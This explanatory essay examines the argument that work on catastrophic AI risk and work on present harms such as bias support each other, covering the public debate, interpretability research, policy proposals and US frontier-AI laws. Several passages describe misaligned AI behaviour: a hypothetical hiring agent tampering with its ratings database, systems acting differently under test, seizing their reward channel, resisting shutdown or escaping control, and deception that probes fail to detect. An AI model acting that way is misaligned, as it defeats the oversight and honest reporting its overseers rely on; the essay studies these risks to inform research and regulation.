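# The argument that work on catastrophic AI risk and work on present AI harms support each other

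## The dispute over AI priorities and the safety side's reply

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Biased systems have offered women lower credit limits than men and steered medical care away from Black patients, and companies have trained image generators on artists' work without paying for it. Many researchers also fear far larger harm from more capable systems, up to human extinction. Since about 2022, people who work on these problems have argued in public over whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from the people AI is harming now.

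Critics of warnings about extinction from AI raise the *distraction objection*, that such talk takes attention, money or political effort from present harms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the Vox journalists Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel each answered, in different ways, that the two concerns need not compete. According to their *complementarity argument*, the two kinds of harm can have common causes, and work on them can share tools and political support.

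*Present harms* are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, lost jobs and injury to users. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or more, through misuse, accident or loss of control. *Extinction risk* is its most extreme case. Writers on both sides also use "existential risk", which is broader than extinction risk because it includes any permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

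### Two communities

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community that works mainly on present harms, fairness and accountability. It grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies make and use technology. AI safety is the community that works mainly on catastrophic risk from more capable AI. Its central technical problem is *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The community has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

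Those descriptions are simplified, and the people they describe often object to them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) set out and challenge the stereotype of each camp in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They found that the camps do differ in values. Safety researchers tend to add up the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both camps doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, want stronger regulation, and back many of the same proposals. The camps' names are also misleading, because reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it singles out.

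### The distraction objection

The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. Bengio was one of them, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

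Some of the angriest replies came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they questioned the Institute's motives, linking it to a vision of enhanced posthumans colonizing space. They also wrote, in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On that view, a story about machines slipping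 out of human control shifts blame away from those people and corporations. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more specific. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they argued that the letter raised the right subjects but focused on the wrong risk in each. They worried less about machines flooding the world with propaganda, as the letter warned, than about people trusting wrong answers. Their example was the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the letter's question about whether to automate away all jobs, they pointed to workers who earned less than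 two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. They also argued that a pause in training new models would do nothing for people whom existing models had already hurt. It could even backfire, they said, because exaggerated fear gives companies a reason to lock down their models, which makes it harder for outside researchers to fix security flaws.

The best-known statement of the objection is Nature's editorial of June 29, 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that doomsday talk does damage in two ways. The image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters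 from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wrote that debates about AI's present risks "are being starved of oxygen". Their examples were autocratic states already using facial recognition to oppress people and opaque algorithms that could deny applicants welfare, medical care or asylum.

A reader could think catastrophe is a real possibility and still accept that officials and reporters have limited time, that the people they listen to shape the rules, and that companies profit from a reputation for building something immensely powerful. This makes the objection hard to dismiss, and it is still being made. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) again put present harms first, partly because researchers face tighter resources. The objection is weakest on evidence, since neither Nature's editors nor Kapoor and Narayanan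 measured the diversion they described, though other researchers have since run experiments on it.

### Four replies

Most of the replies are older than Nature's editorial, and the earliest came before the pause letter. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published on August 10, 2022, Piper described one set of teams working on privacy and bias and another working on the risk that human oversight fails as systems grow more powerful. She wrote that they were often "working on similar problems", and she compared alignment to the problem of bias on a much larger scale. Piper wanted overlapping research and better manners between the camps, but she did not offer rules that would serve both. She mentioned lawmakers mainly as people who understand AI too poorly to regulate it well. In 2023, Samuel, her colleague at Vox, extended the argument to regulation that could serve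 both camps.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that preventing human extinction from AI should rank with pandemics and nuclear war among the world's priorities. It does not mention discrimination, privacy or jobs. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could all sign.

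The statement itself does not mention present harms, but the texts around it do. Its preamble refers to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explains that the statement is meant to make the most severe ones easier to discuss. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff called it crucial to address the harm that people around the world already feel, and Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. Elsewhere Hendrycks added systemic bias to the list and said that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted him as adding that it would be reckless to prioritize only present harms and also reckless to ignore them. In a separate document, the Center named three policies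 that it thought would help with both present harms and the most severe risks.

A critic could fairly answer that newspapers printed the sentence and few readers saw the rest. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) asked why the Center had singled out extinction when its own preamble acknowledged other serious risks. They argued that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centers and hand everything over to governments. "Yes/and" does not fully answer the distraction objection either, because Hendrycks was describing what societies are able to do, while the critics were objecting to what editors and ministers were doing that spring.

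Bengio's reply is the fullest. He had worked on the social effects of AI for years, including on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and on June 24, 2023, he published a long list of questions and answers. In the preamble to Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he counted severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, alongside mass death. The definition already narrows the gap, since a critic who fears facial recognition in the hands of autocrats is then worried about an early stage of something on Bengio's own list. Question 16 is the distraction objection itself. "I do not think that it is an either/or choice," he answered, and gave three reasons:

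- Many current problems, including discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies, belong to the larger problem of alignment, because the goals of AI systems and of the firms that build them do not match what society needs.
- Regulation, oversight, audits and tests for potential harm are needed against unfair systems today and dangerous ones later.
- Press coverage of existential risk was speeding up political debate about AI in general, and so helping the cause of current harms "more than any other previous attempt".

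For the last of these, Bengio cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then the US president and the British prime minister. This evidence is weak, because a declaration is not a rule. It is also awkward, because Nature's editors saw an example of the distraction in the same British government, which had invoked existential danger in its June 7 announcement of an AI safety summit.

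People outside the safety side also refused to choose between present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, belonged to an AI policy working group at the Institute for Advanced Study. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she wrote that the group's members agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

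### The climate analogy

Piper and Bengio both compared AI to climate change. Piper argued that AI researchers could behave as climate scientists do. Those who study the present effects of warming do not condemn colleagues who study the long-term ones, and those who model the worst cases do not tell heat-wave researchers that they are wasting their time. Bengio asked whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan, two volunteers on the Center's statement, wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that governments regularly plan for climate effects twenty years out, so a danger from AI that is a couple of decades away is not too remote to plan for.

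Bengio's version is logically sound, since a present harm is no reason to ignore a later one. The problem is that the comparison relies on the two harms sharing an accepted cause and a remedy, as drought and sea-level rise do. Both result from warming caused by greenhouse gases, and climate researchers agree on this. Someone who worries about drought therefore already accepts the mechanism that will raise the sea, and cutting emissions helps with both.

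AI researchers have no such agreement. According to Bristow and colleagues, a root difference between the camps is arguably how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of that in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" that rests on dubious assumptions and runs into physical limits. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* referred to "long-term imagined risks." To someone who holds these views, the climate analogy assumes the point in dispute.

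Remedies for catastrophic risk and for present harms may also conflict, unlike emission cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor later argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters "much worse" if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose typical harms include inequality.

In a direct answer to Nature's editors, the philosopher Huw Price defended concern for both kinds of harm without requiring any consensus. He argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, by his estimate, and he suggested that figure as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. Anyone who wants to set extinction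 aside would then need near-certainty, and leading scientists disagree too much for that. Price considered the objection that such a rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough outcome, and he replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply again relies on the contested estimates, but it requires only that they are not absurd, which is much less than the climate analogy requires. His rule does not determine how much of a limited budget the risk should get, and he accepted that finite time and money force choices.

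### Three separate claims

The complementarity argument bundles together three claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand.

The *shared causes* claim is that present and future harms come from the same problems, mainly the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend and the pressure on companies to release them too early. Piper, Bengio, and Brauner and Chan all made versions of it. The claim fails if these problems are alike only in name, so that fixing a biased hiring tool would not help engineers learn to control a system that can plan.

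The claim of *shared rules* is that the same audits, tests and oversight address both catastrophic risks and present harms. Shared causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for this to be true. One building inspector can check both wiring and drains, though the two have different faults. But a precaution against one problem can also hinder work on another. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, worry that locking down models to prevent misuse gets in the way of people looking for present flaws.

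The claim of *no crowding out* is that giving more attention or resources to one concern does not reduce what the other gets. Hendrycks's "yes/and" is only this claim. Bengio went further and said that attention to extinction was helping. Showing that the two concerns have common causes or call for common rules would not prove Hendrycks or Bengio right, because legislators with time for only one AI bill might accept everything Bengio wrote about alignment and audits and still have to decide whose problem goes into it first.

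## The claim that present and future harms share causes

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues, stated that present and emerging risks "often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions". The paper did not specify the mechanisms. For support it cited a magazine article by Brauner and Chan, and Brauner was also a co-author of the paper.

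Only one of the paper's two later versions keeps the sentence. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) left it word for word in the manuscript of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that they posted themselves. The version published in *Science* goes straight from the possible extinction of humanity to a warning that society is not on track to handle the risks, though it still mentions ongoing harms and includes a call for methods to reduce bias. The *Science* version also trims much else from its opening pages on progress and risks, so the sentence was probably cut to save space rather than because of a change of mind.

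The claim can mean two things, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that one technical defect produces both kinds of harm, so that a biased hiring tool and an uncontrollable agent are small and large cases of the same failure. The second is that present harms make a later catastrophe more likely by weakening the institutions that would have to prevent it.

### One defect at two scales

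The supposed defect is a gap between what people want and what they can measure. Designers want something vague, such as a fair decision or a helpful answer, but give the system a measurable substitute, which it then optimizes. Bengio tied this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that looked good stops being good once someone optimizes for it. He counted bias and discrimination as misalignment that already exists. Piper described alignment as a larger version of the bias problem for a similar reason. She argued that society is handing more and more decisions to systems that nobody fully understands or can always audit.

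In an invented example, a company wants to hire people who will do their jobs well. It cannot measure the job performance of people it has never employed, so its engineers use its recruiters' decisions from the past ten years as a substitute, training a model to predict whom the recruiters would have invited to interview. If the recruiters preferred men, signs that an applicant is a man help the model predict correctly, so training strengthens its use of those signs. The model scores well when the engineers test it on other past decisions, because those decisions contain the same preference. Once the company starts using the model, it rejects qualified women.

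Now suppose the company replaces the model with an agent that runs recruitment by itself, finding candidates, writing to them, keeping the files and planning over several weeks. The engineers reward it for the ratings that managers give new employees after a month. Those ratings also stand in for good work, and training again strengthens whatever raises them. The agent may learn to find better people, but it may also learn to send candidates to lenient managers or leave bad references out of the file. If it can get into the database that holds the ratings, the most effective way to raise them would be to change them there.

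In both cases, developers choose a substitute for what they want, and training fits the system to that substitute. But the hiring model copies a fault that people already had, while the agent searches for ways to raise its ratings and may find one that nobody showed it. Goodhart's law therefore fits the agent better than the hiring model. Better records of who did well would fix much of what is wrong with the hiring model, but better ratings would not remove the agent's incentive to tamper with them.

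The agent would also be harder to audit than the hiring model, which gives an auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. Bengio and colleagues warned that advanced systems might behave differently during a test, and that future systems might take control of the channel that delivers their reward. In 2024 they wrote that this kind of takeover was known only from theory or laboratory experiments.

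Research on language models complicates the hiring half of the example. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test of ten models on real, anonymized résumés. Seven were biased against men in at least one industry, and changing the content of the résumés made little difference. A model that had only copied recruiters' old preference for men would favor men. The direction of the bias may depend on how the user frames the task and on gendered wording in the job advertisement. This case is closer to the alignment problem than the older hiring model was, because a general-purpose system has picked up a tendency that nobody chose and its developers cannot easily trace.

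### What interpretability has found

If bias and deception had a common technical basis, tools for finding one might help find the other. The best test so far comes from *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions in these numbers, which are patterns that grow stronger or weaker with a property of the text, such as whether an applicant is a woman.

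Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the method to hiring. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these details, the instruction no longer prevented differences of up to 12 percent in interview rates between racial groups and between men and women. The models tested included leading commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Karvonen and Marks also found the directions that tracked race and gender and neutralized them while the model was running, which reduced the bias in every scenario they tried.

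In a related technique, researchers who study deception train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to label its answer honest or deceptive. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, built probes that distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with accuracy that peaked above 90 percent. On the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and can catch deception that a model never puts into words.

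The two fields share people as well as methods. *Telling FIBS* lists earlier work by Marks and Max Tegmark among the probes that this research builds on. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also gave interpretability as an example of a method that moved from social risks to existential ones, but added that researchers still have to work out what else such methods need to deal with catastrophe.

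Deception is harder to detect than gender bias, however. To check for gender bias, a researcher can change the name on a résumé and see whether the decision changes, though *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used identical résumés under different names, concluded that a fair measurement needs many kinds of question. No equally simple swap turns an honest answer into a deceptive one. A probe also needs some internal signal that appears whenever a model deceives, and according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), it is unclear whether such a signal exists. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. *Telling FIBS* also cites two failures from 2026: access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditor, and probes were ineffective on a model with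 a hidden goal, the case that worries safety researchers most.

These results better support the claim that the same tools work on present and future harms than the claim that those harms share causes. An X-ray machine can show both fractures and tumors, even though they have different causes.

### Bounded and unbounded problems

Some people on the safety side reject Piper's comparison altogether. They say bias is a bounded problem. An unfair credit model can wrong a great many people, but it affects only the decision a bank uses it for, and it cannot cause human extinction. A capable autonomous agent could take almost any action. Unlike a credit model, it might also come out of training with a goal of its own, different from the one its designers wrote down.

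Bengio partly answered this by arguing that the gap in power between an AI system and people amplifies even a slight mismatch between what they intend and what it pursues. Companies show the same pattern, in his view, since the most powerful ones are the best at finding loopholes in the law and lobbying to change it. If he is right, a credit model is limited because it is weak, and we can learn little from its limits about why it goes wrong. The line between present and future systems has also become less clear since 2022, when Piper compared narrow prediction tools with hypothetical future systems. One general-purpose model can now both screen résumés and work as an agent.

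Bengio's answer defends the claim that the harms share a cause, but it does not make the research transferable. People who study bias can release a system, measure the damage, correct it and try again. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared its authors' own hiring model, which had safeguards against bias, with several general language models, and concluded that hiring can be fair without being less accurate. The researchers were evaluating their own product, but they could test it on real applicants. Nobody can count on a second attempt after losing control of a powerful agent. The defect may well be the same in both cases, but what engineers learn from fixing biased systems covers only part of what they need to know to control powerful agents.

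### Discrimination that works as intended

Critics on the ethics side think the comparison blames the wrong thing. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, argued in 2023 that looking at safety through the "speculative lens" of alignment misses bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* pointed out that an organization's objectives differ from those of the people inside it, however sincere they are, and described much alignment research as a way of building a product people will pay for.

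An employer who does not want to hire women could buy a model that carries out this wish perfectly. The model would be aligned in the usual sense, since it does what its user intends, but the women it rejects would still suffer discrimination. Better ways of specifying goals would not help them, because the employer's goal is to discriminate.

Bengio can avoid this objection only with his wider test of whether AI systems and the companies around them serve society. The prejudiced employer fails that test, but so does a factory that pollutes a river. "Misalignment" then means any harm that somebody's incentives produce, and work on reward signals and probes does not change an employer's incentives.

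Present and future harms still share a narrower cause, which lies in institutions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy AI unsafely, accidents in complex organizations, and rogue AI. Only rogue AI is mainly about a system with the wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues likewise expected that companies, armies and governments might have to cut back on human checks or lose to rivals who did. An employer who lets software reject applications that nobody has read, because that is cheaper, is already cutting back on human checks.

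The essay in Reboot went further and argued that every extinction scenario requires a society that has chosen to hand its decisions to algorithms. One reader replied that this leaves out the scenario people usually have in mind, in which an AI escapes without anyone having ceded power to it. The reader was right about the omission, but haste and weak checks would also make an escape more likely, so the institutional cause applies even without a deliberate handover.

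### Present harms as a source of later risk

The other meaning of the claim does not require bias and loss of control to be the same technical problem. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrowed a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. A *risk factor* is a situation that may not itself be an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely, or makes people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example. They traced several ways in which existing AI could act as a risk factor:

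- Recommendation systems that maximize engagement spread angry and false material. Voters become more divided, legislatures find it harder to act, and the public is less likely to cooperate in a pandemic.
- States that see themselves in an AI race skip precautions, neglect other dangers and come closer to war.
- Technology companies become hard for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search service.
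- Surveillance tools could help a repressive regime to last indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died.

The engagement example fits both versions of the claim. The company measures time spent on the site, which is a poor substitute for what its users or society want, and the system that optimizes for this measure damages public debate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called this a form of "reward hacking" for the human mind, using safety researchers' term for a system exploiting flaws in its reward.

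Bengio responded to the worry that fear of extinction from AI could lead to a surveillance state. He wrote that an authoritarian government lacks checks on its own mistakes, and that its leaders may convince themselves that they will be safe if AI goes wrong. He concluded that protecting democracy from disinformation and from machines that pose as people would also lower existential risk.

Kasirzadeh turned the idea into a separate theory of how catastrophe might happen. In the *decisive* account, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the *accumulative* account, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. Her example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, job losses and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents, markets crash, people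 who no longer trust any news source cannot agree on what happened, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but societies recovered from it, so it does little to support the claim that they cannot recover from such shocks. Kasirzadeh called for simulations to test the theory, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described comparisons between their pathways as "speculative at best". Both papers offer plausible mechanisms without estimating how much any of them adds to the risk.

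The mechanisms also cover present harms unevenly. They clearly include disinformation, surveillance and corporate power, but biased hiring does not appear in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, and Kasirzadeh accepted that not every social risk has existential implications. An ethics researcher might reasonably object that discrimination matters whether or not it adds to existential risk, because a woman who loses a job because of a biased model has been wronged either way.

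## The claim that the same rules address both

The most concrete argument for shared rules is in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page paper from the Center for AI Safety dated early June 2023, about a week after the statement on extinction. The paper endorses three proposals that others had made to deal with present harms and explains why each would also make a catastrophe less likely.

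### Three borrowed proposals

Two of the proposals came from an April 2023 policy brief led by the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies. European legislators were then drafting the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It treats résumé screening as high-risk, for example, but not poem writing. A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT has no fixed use, so most of the duties in the original draft would not have applied to its developer. The brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), asked legislators to close this gap. Kapoor and Narayanan signed it, as did Hendrycks and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Weeks later, some of these signatories were on opposite sides of the public argument over the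 extinction statement.

The first demand concerned legal liability, which determines who pays for damage. A rival draft of the Act gave developers some duties but let them opt out by writing in the instructions that nobody should use the model for anything high-risk. If a small firm built a résumé screener on a large company's model, and the model made the screener biased, the small firm would be responsible for a fault it could not see or fix. The Center agreed with AI Now that developers should not be able to disclaim responsibility. It added that a company facing liability has a reason to prioritize safety from the start. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, developers would be liable for harms ranging from copyright infringement to the creation of chemical weapons.

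The brief also called for regulation throughout a product's life, beginning with the collection of training data. If a model has absorbed prejudice or memorized somebody's medical records, every product built on it has the same problem, and only the original developer has the access needed to fix it. The Center thought that rules on training data might also help stop AI systems from learning the wrong goals. It also welcomed the fact that developers who have to source data responsibly will work more slowly, which would reduce "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". AI Now did not ask for slower progress in its brief. The two groups wanted the same rule partly for different reasons, and they could disagree about how strict it should be.

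The third proposal was human oversight, meaning that a person can overrule an automated decision. The Center argued that this person could catch biased or false outputs, and could also detect and disable a hazardous system before it did harm. It quoted a demand that a human be able to "intercede in order to override a decision", but the newsletter attributed the words to AI Now and the one-page paper attributed them to the proposed AI Act. AI Now's brief contains neither the words nor a proposal for human oversight. The final Act contains the idea in different words. Article 14, which SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes, requires that a person be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system. So two of the Center's proposals came from AI ethics researchers and the third from European legislators.

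### Audits, licenses and a slower pace

Bengio had already named oversight, audits and tests in his June 2023 answers, and he gave a US Senate subcommittee the details on July 25. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) asked for independent audits and for safety documentation before training, before release and afterwards. He also wanted governments to monitor advanced systems, register models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and license the people and companies with access to the most capable ones. He wrote that the rules should cover all current and expected harms, with "more severe risks requiring more scrutiny".

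Some of these measures would help with both kinds of harm. An auditor with good documentation can look for unfair lending as well as dangerous abilities, and labels on AI-generated content make deception harder at any scale. Other measures on the list have little to do with present harms such as unfair lending. Bengio wanted to limit what highly capable systems can do on the internet and to restrict biotechnology companies' sharing of sensitive data.

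Brauner and Chan also put audits at the center of their shared program, along with human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and data, and more money for research on safety and social impact. They pointed out that auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and argued that they might later catch an AI system copying itself or escaping control. One law could require both kinds of audit, but an audit for loss of control would be much harder, because an advanced system might behave differently during a test. Brauner and Chan accepted that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk.

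The bluntest remedy proposed for both present harms and catastrophic risk was delay. Samuel (2023), in *The case for slowing down AI*, argued that people who worry only about bias also have a reason to slow AI development until engineers know more and better regulations exist. Her example was an Amazon hiring algorithm that learned to reject women, and she described many present risks as "this same alignment problem writ small". She suggested giving academics public computing power, so that researchers without a profit motive could counterbalance companies, and making reckless AI work a source of shame. Delay would keep new biased systems off the market but leave the old ones in use. Kapoor and Narayanan made the same objection to the pause letter.

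Vox also praised a longer AI Now report that spring as a practical roadmap for policymakers. AI Now wanted companies to prove that their products do no harm, an important overlap with Bengio's call to ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". But the report also urged policymakers to stop treating audits as the main response to harmful AI. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, explained that audits leave underfunded outsiders to police multibillion-dollar companies. A leading group on the ethics side therefore distrusts audits, the tool that Bengio, Brauner and Chan most expected both camps to share.

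### Three cases

The Center's three tools are easier to judge against particular harms. Suppose an employer's screening model rejects qualified women, a teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, and a model gives expert help to someone building a biological weapon.

Liability fits the teenager's death best, because there is an identifiable victim, a company that made the product and usually a record of the conversations. The family still has to prove that the chatbot contributed. Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over such deaths. A woman rejected by a screening model would find it harder to bring a claim, because she may never learn that software made the decision or how it treated other applicants.

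In the weapon case, a lawsuit comes after the attack, and the damage may be far more than the developer can pay. A company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most 1 percent of it. Its owners lose the same amount whether the damage is $100 billion or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or compensate. Liability can still make a developer more careful in general, as the Center hoped, but it gives the weakest incentive to prevent the largest harms. Kolt (2024) made the related point that AI companies have little reason to install adequate safeguards against harms spread across a whole society, because they do not bear those harms themselves.

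Scrutiny during development works best against the weapon, because a developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen and hold the model back if it does. Testing during development is less reliable for hiring. Karvonen and Marks found that bias returned when they added ordinary details about an employer. A developer testing the model in isolation would not see this, so someone has to test the tool where the employer uses it. The chatbot falls between these cases, because a developer can simulate long conversations with a distressed teenager but cannot anticipate all of them. AI Now's brief warned that there was no stable "state of the art" for evaluating general-purpose models, and that a narrow set of required tests could turn into a checkbox exercise.

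Human oversight seems to fit hiring best, since a recruiter can review a rejection before it goes out, but even there it often disappoints. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, concluded in EDPS (2025) that many common assumptions about how well people monitor automated systems are too optimistic. Its later checklist, EDPS (2026), advised that a system that needs frequent human correction should not be used until it is fixed. For the teenager, oversight would require an employee or another system to watch private conversations, which would reduce one present harm but add to another, the loss of privacy. In the weapon case, the person overseeing the model is the one who wants the weapon, so Bengio's proposal to screen users' requests for dangerous content would do more than any right to overrule the output.

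Human oversight may also fail against a system that resists it, because a stop button does not help if the system has found a way around it. Bengio told the senators that an AI might conclude it has to avoid being turned off to reach its goal.

### What the new laws cover

Three US states have passed laws on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

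The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version virtually identical.

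Ordinary discrimination falls outside this definition. A hiring model that unfairly rejects ten thousand women does not kill or injure anyone, and discrimination is not among the listed crimes. The women may lose a lot of money in total, but lost wages are probably not damage to property, and the losses come from thousands of separate decisions. Many hiring tools are also far too small to meet the computing threshold.

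The teenager's death probably falls outside these laws as well. One death is well short of 50, but the laws also require developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. These include any loss of control over a frontier model that causes a death or bodily injury, so a single victim can be enough. A lawyer might argue that a company has lost control of a chatbot that encourages suicide, but the phrase more naturally describes a system that its developer can no longer direct or stop. A model that helps build a weapon capable of killing hundreds is the kind of case the legislators had in mind.

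The state laws mainly use scrutiny, one of the Center's three tools. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The laws do not require human oversight or give victims a new right to sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only each state's attorney general can enforce them. But New York's law leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so a rejected applicant can still bring an ordinary discrimination claim.

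Illinois came closest to what Bengio, Brauner and Chan wanted. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own published plan. That plan is about catastrophic risk, so a company could pass every audit even if its model ranked women below equally qualified men.

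Legislators could have written broader rules. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed one published plan for public safety and child protection, and one channel for reporting incidents with frontier models or chatbots. As introduced, it would have covered both harm to a teenager and the risk of a weapon, though its summary does not mention discrimination.

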